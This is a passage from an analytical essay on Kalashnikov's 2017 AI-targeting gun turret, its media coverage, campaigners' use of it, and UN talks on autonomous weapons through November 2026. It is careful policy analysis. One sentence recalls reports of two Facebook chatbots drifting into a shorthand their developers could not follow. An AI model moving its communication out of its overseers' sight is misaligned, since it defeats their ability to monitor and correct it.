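Some outlets linked the gun to the *Terminator* films. On 18 July, the foreign-policy magazine The National Interest changed the story's framing by reprinting the Task & Purpose article with the same text but a new headline, *The Company That Built the AK-47 Is Developing a Real Life 'Terminator'* (2017). The article never mentions the film. New Atlas built its story around the "Terminator conundrum", an informal Pentagon name for the dilemma over whether to let machines make lethal decisions. GunsAmerica asked its readers whether this was "the start of Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the films.

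The comparison fit other news about AI that summer. In July, according to The War Zone, Elon Musk told American state governors that people would not react to the dangers of AI until they saw robots killing people in the street. That month there were also sensational reports about two Facebook chatbots that had slipped into a shorthand their developers could not follow. But the film is about machines that turn on their makers, not about whether a guard has to press the trigger, which was the open question about Kalashnikov's turret.

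The company's name probably drew as much attention to the story as the technology did. Task & Purpose, The National Interest, Vice, Bedard and The Express Tribune all put the AK-47 in their headlines. Bedard added that the rifle was simple to use and very hard to jam, but that doesn't show how well a neural network recognises people. The 2015 open letter had already warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", using the rifle as a byword for a weapon that spreads everywhere. Both RT and VICE News quoted the line, which seemed to become literal in 2017 when the rifle's own manufacturer announced its neural-network gun.

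Defense One presented the announcement as a contrast between Russia and the United States. It wrote that a 2012 Pentagon directive barred machines from taking lethal action without human supervision. It also quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who had said in 2015 that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions". Task & Purpose and Bearing Arms repeated parts of this coverage.

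The contrast between Russia and the United States was too sharp. For this weapon, the evidence on the Russian side was TASS's phrase about decisions. The War Zone quoted the US directive as requiring designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not oblige anyone to approve each shot. The War Zone also reported that in August 2017 the US Air Force asked industry for AI to help the crew of a light attack plane find targets. The Air Force was willing to consider equipment that would itself decide whether to launch a bomb or missile.

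Some writers used the contrast to argue for more autonomy in American weapons. Task & Purpose advised military planners to reconsider their priorities "sooner rather than later". New Atlas cited an essay, co-written by a retired US Army colonel, which argued that an army whose robots must wait for human approval will react more slowly than one whose robots need none, and that the enemy may be able to hack the communications link that carries the approval. If that is right, Kalashnikov's announcement was a reason for the United States to build autonomous weapons too. New Atlas also presented the announcement as a sign that the UN's slow work towards a ban was falling behind.

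## How did campaigners and diplomats use the claim?

Campaigners cited the module less often than the news coverage might suggest. A few advocates and magazines pointed to it as a sign that killer robots were coming. But the best-known appeal of that summer, an open letter to the United Nations from founders of technology companies, did not mention it. People connected the letter with the module partly because both made news in the same week.

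### Four days in August 2017

On Saturday 19 August, Kalashnikov's chief executive told TASS that the company hoped to begin serial production. The next day the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The Convention (CCW) is the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. These states had set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) for formal talks, and its first meeting was due to open on Monday 21 August. The Army-2017 arms fair opened on Tuesday 22 August.

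The dates seem to have been a coincidence, since nothing suggests that either side was responding to the other. The founders wrote their letter for the day of the Geneva meeting, which was also the opening day of a large AI conference in Melbourne. Kalashnikov had said in early July that it would show the module at the fair.

The Geneva meeting did not take place, because some states had not paid their contributions. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) named Brazil as the most notable debtor. The talks were postponed to November, 19 months after states had last met on the subject in April 2016.

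Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised the letter. When it was released, 116 people from 26 countries had signed it, including Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the founders of two Russian robotics firms. The signatories asked the GGE to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and to avoid the weapons' destabilising effects. They also offered technical advice, but they did not ask for a ban.

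The press release from Walsh's university, which the institute reposted as *Killer robots* (2017), did say that the companies were urging the UN to ban the weapons. Walsh and several signatories supported a ban in the remarks it quoted, but a founder could have signed the letter while preferring looser rules. Morris (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release, although his own article was headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*. Walsh had helped to organise the 2015 letter, which did call for a ban. The softer wording of 2017 may have made it easier for company founders to sign.

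Neither the letter nor the press release names Kalashnikov. Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, the first to sign, said in the release that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now", but he gave no example. Journalists supplied their own examples. VICE mentioned South Korean sentry guns and the British company BAE Systems, while Morris listed Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE. In September, The Next Web made its own link between the letter and Kalashnikov.

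### What advocates said about the module

On 12 July, within a week of the announcement, Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, tweeted "KILLER ROBOT coming soon for Russia" and added that Kalashnikov were "no slouches". VICE News reproduced the tweet, in which he tagged his committee and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against the weapons. Sharkey was alerting the Campaign to the news, so the tweet is evidence of his view, not the Campaign's. "Coming soon" was fair, since the company had promised to exhibit a product, but by writing "killer robot" Sharkey assumed that the gun would fire without a person's command, which Kalashnikov had not said.

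The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the open letter rather than Kalashnikov's claim. In *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, it urged states to use the GGE to begin negotiating a ban by the end of 2018. The module does not appear there or in Human Rights Watch's article on the letter. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, pointed to the letter again on 30 August at a German event for diplomats (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017). An appeal from more than a hundred people who built AI was probably more useful to her than a gun whose abilities nobody outside Kalashnikov could check.

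PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign, did cite the module in *State of AI* (2019). The report kept close to TASS's wording about targets and decisions, quoted Kalashnikov's spokeswoman accurately, and added that no such module seemed to have gone on sale. Few journalists had been as careful. The Campaign later put the report on its website but did not write it.

Later in 2019, PAX surveyed 50 arms companies. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) rated Kalashnikov's parent group, Rostec, as one of 30 companies of "high concern", meaning that they worked on relevant technology and had not given a meaningful answer about human control. Slijper's examples of Rostec's work included two loitering munitions, the Uran-9 robot and an unmanned tank, but not the neural-network module. He listed sentry guns made by two South Korean companies and an Israeli one, so he did not exclude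 the module for being a gun turret. The most likely reason is that Kalashnikov by then had other products with more tangible results.

### The *Scientific American* editorial

Scientific American relied on the gun more heavily. Its editors wrote that killer robots were "no technophobic fantasy" and offered Kalashnikov's gun as their first evidence. They also mentioned $18 billion of planned American investment in autonomous systems and a Pentagon demonstration of a swarm of more than 100 small unarmed drones, but the gun was their only example of a specific weapon that would decide whether to shoot.

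The editors also argued that existing AI cannot work out people's intentions or reliably tell civilians from combatants. They asked who would be responsible when a machine killed someone, and warned that small states or terrorists could build cheap versions. They concluded that states should ban the weapons before armies had them. If CCW talks remained stalled, they argued, willing states could agree a treaty elsewhere, as states had done for land mines and cluster munitions.

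The announcement is weak evidence that Kalashnikov had a working autonomous weapon, since the company published no trial results. But the editors' argument did not depend on the gun working well. They feared that armies would use software that could not tell civilians from fighters, and a crude turret would give them more reason for that fear than a good one.

The claim is better evidence of Kalashnikov's intentions. The company evidently wanted to sell something it could call fully automated. That does not establish that the Russian army had ordered it, or that the automation extended to firing. The editors' phrase "shoot/no-shoot" is unsourced and does not settle whether the gun could fire automatically. The company's 2018 description of its AI gun station, which explicitly refers to a decision about opening fire, would have supported their argument much better.

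The announcement also suggests what Kalashnikov thought customers wanted. Slijper noted that some arms makers seem to treat a high level of autonomy as a selling point, while others stress that a person is in charge. The Polish company WB Group did both when it described its Warmate drone as a "fully autonomous solution" whose operator "has full control". Kalashnikov's phrase "fully automated" may also have been sales language, and the announcement does not prove that the gun had buyers.

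Advocates reply, with good reason, that a preventive ban has to come before the weapon is in general use, so it makes little sense to demand a finished weapon as proof that the ban is needed. Once an army has bought such guns and trained with them, it will be reluctant to give them up. CCW states accepted this reasoning in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had adopted them. On this view, a major arms maker's wish to build such a gun is enough to justify a ban.

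Some of the case for a ban does not depend on intent either. At the GGE's April 2018 meeting, Human Rights Watch (2018) appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, to argue that states should not develop weapons that offend against the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. This argument, if correct, already applied before Kalashnikov's announcement.

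The reply is convincing about whether states should negotiate, but less so about how quickly. The open letter warned, "We do not have long to act", and the editorial began by saying that the killer machines were coming. Such claims depend on how well the weapons work and whether armies are buying them. A turret that apparently missed its promised production date is poor evidence of urgency. Overstating what it could do also risked weakening campaigners' case for a preemptive ban, because a ban could no longer be preemptive if Kalashnikov had really shown a fully autonomous weapon in 2017. In 2018 Human Rights Watch was still writing that such weapons "could become a reality in the foreseeable future".

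A gun like this would also raise the question of where a ban should stop. According to the editorial, the Campaign would have exempted defensive systems that fire automatically at incoming warheads. A turret guarding a depot is also defensive, but it shoots at people. The coalition's *Annual Report 2025*, published under its shorter name, Stop Killer Robots, records that it asked states in March that year to prohibit systems that target people. That prohibition would cover a turret that fired at intruders without a guard's command, even if its purpose was defensive.

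### Russia's position in Geneva

Some American writers also treated the module as evidence of Russian intent and used it to argue for an arms race. It therefore mattered whether Russia would accept limits, and its official position sounded encouraging. Bendett's *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018) quoted that position as the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control". He thought the Russian debate was moving towards keeping a person involved in every lethal decision. The article also repeated the story that Kalashnikov would launch "autonomous combat drones", but Bendett saw no need for immediate alarm in the West, except perhaps about electronic warfare.

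Russia's support for human control committed it to very little, because it defined autonomous weapons narrowly. In a working paper for the GGE's March 2019 meeting, quoted by PAX, it described them as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". A loitering munition, which is used up in its attack like a missile, could count as ordnance and fall outside the definition. If switching a weapon on counts as involvement, the definition would also exclude a turret that a guard switches on at dusk and leaves to choose targets and fire by itself, so Russian companies could sell such guns while Russia condemned the loss of human control.

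Britain, like Russia, had a demanding standard for what counted as autonomous. According to PAX, it defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher level intent and direction", which would exclude a turret that only sorted camera images into people and vehicles.

The Russian paper also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, whose mental and physical state affects their judgement. A sentry gun could have this advantage, since guards get tired and frightened, but only if its software is accurate. The argument is also an odd one for a government to make if it regards human control as indispensable.

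Russia resisted the talks on procedure as well as substance. PAX reported that in November 2018 Russia tried to cut the following year's GGE meetings from ten days to five, citing the CCW's finances and the early finish of previous meetings. States settled on seven days. The United States also opposed a ban. It argued, according to Scientific American, that its own policy already kept military personnel in control and that premature regulation could hold back AI research.

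None of this shows that the turret itself was an issue in the negotiations. To find out whether a delegate ever cited it, someone would have to go through the GGE's records from November 2017 onwards.

### The talks in 2026

By the end of 2025, most states wanted to go further. Stop Killer Robots counted 46 that had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the GGE's draft text. That December, 164 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new resolution by a similar majority, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

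The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block an agreement, even one that a large majority supports. In September 2026 these countries did agree on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, called the GGE's report "heavily watered-down".

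The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and seven countries proposed starting them. One was Brazil, whose unpaid dues had contributed to the cancellation of the first GGE meeting. Its ambassador complained that "Diplomats are very slow", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

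Løvold followed the bargaining over the wording through the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had been replaced with "elaborate" and the second had been deleted. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

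Løvold blames both Russia and the United States and reports that both had weakened earlier drafts, but the last-minute objections he describes were Russia's. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This is hearsay reported by an advocate of a treaty, but it is consistent with Russia's conduct since 2018.

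The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Her concession is easier to defend than her praise, because states have a date but Russia can still use its veto in 2028. Løvold concluded that governments serious about the problem would have to act outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch had suggested this in August 2017 if the talks continued to stall.

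### The examples advocates use now

Advocates can now point to the use of autonomous weapons in war. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) attributes the latest call for a treaty to the growing use of these weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. This change had begun by 2019, when Slijper opened his report with the Kargu, a Turkish loitering munition that its maker expected to be deployed near the Syrian border.

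A weapon in use is better evidence than an announcement, but a remotely piloted weapon can still be mistaken for an autonomous one. Many military drones have a human pilot who chooses the target, so a war fought with drones is not necessarily one in which machines choose whom to kill. ABC News gives a narrower version of the activists' claim, that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances and have not yet spread widely. Kalashnikov's announcement could not have supported even this claim, which is much more modest than Deen's.

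Stop Killer Robots has also broadened its campaign beyond weapons that attack by themselves to include AI systems that help soldiers find and select targets. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* argues that this software speeds up attacks so much that meaningful human control becomes impossible. These systems are not autonomous weapons if a person still orders each strike, but an officer with a few seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is in much the same position as a guard with ten seconds to cancel a turret's shot.
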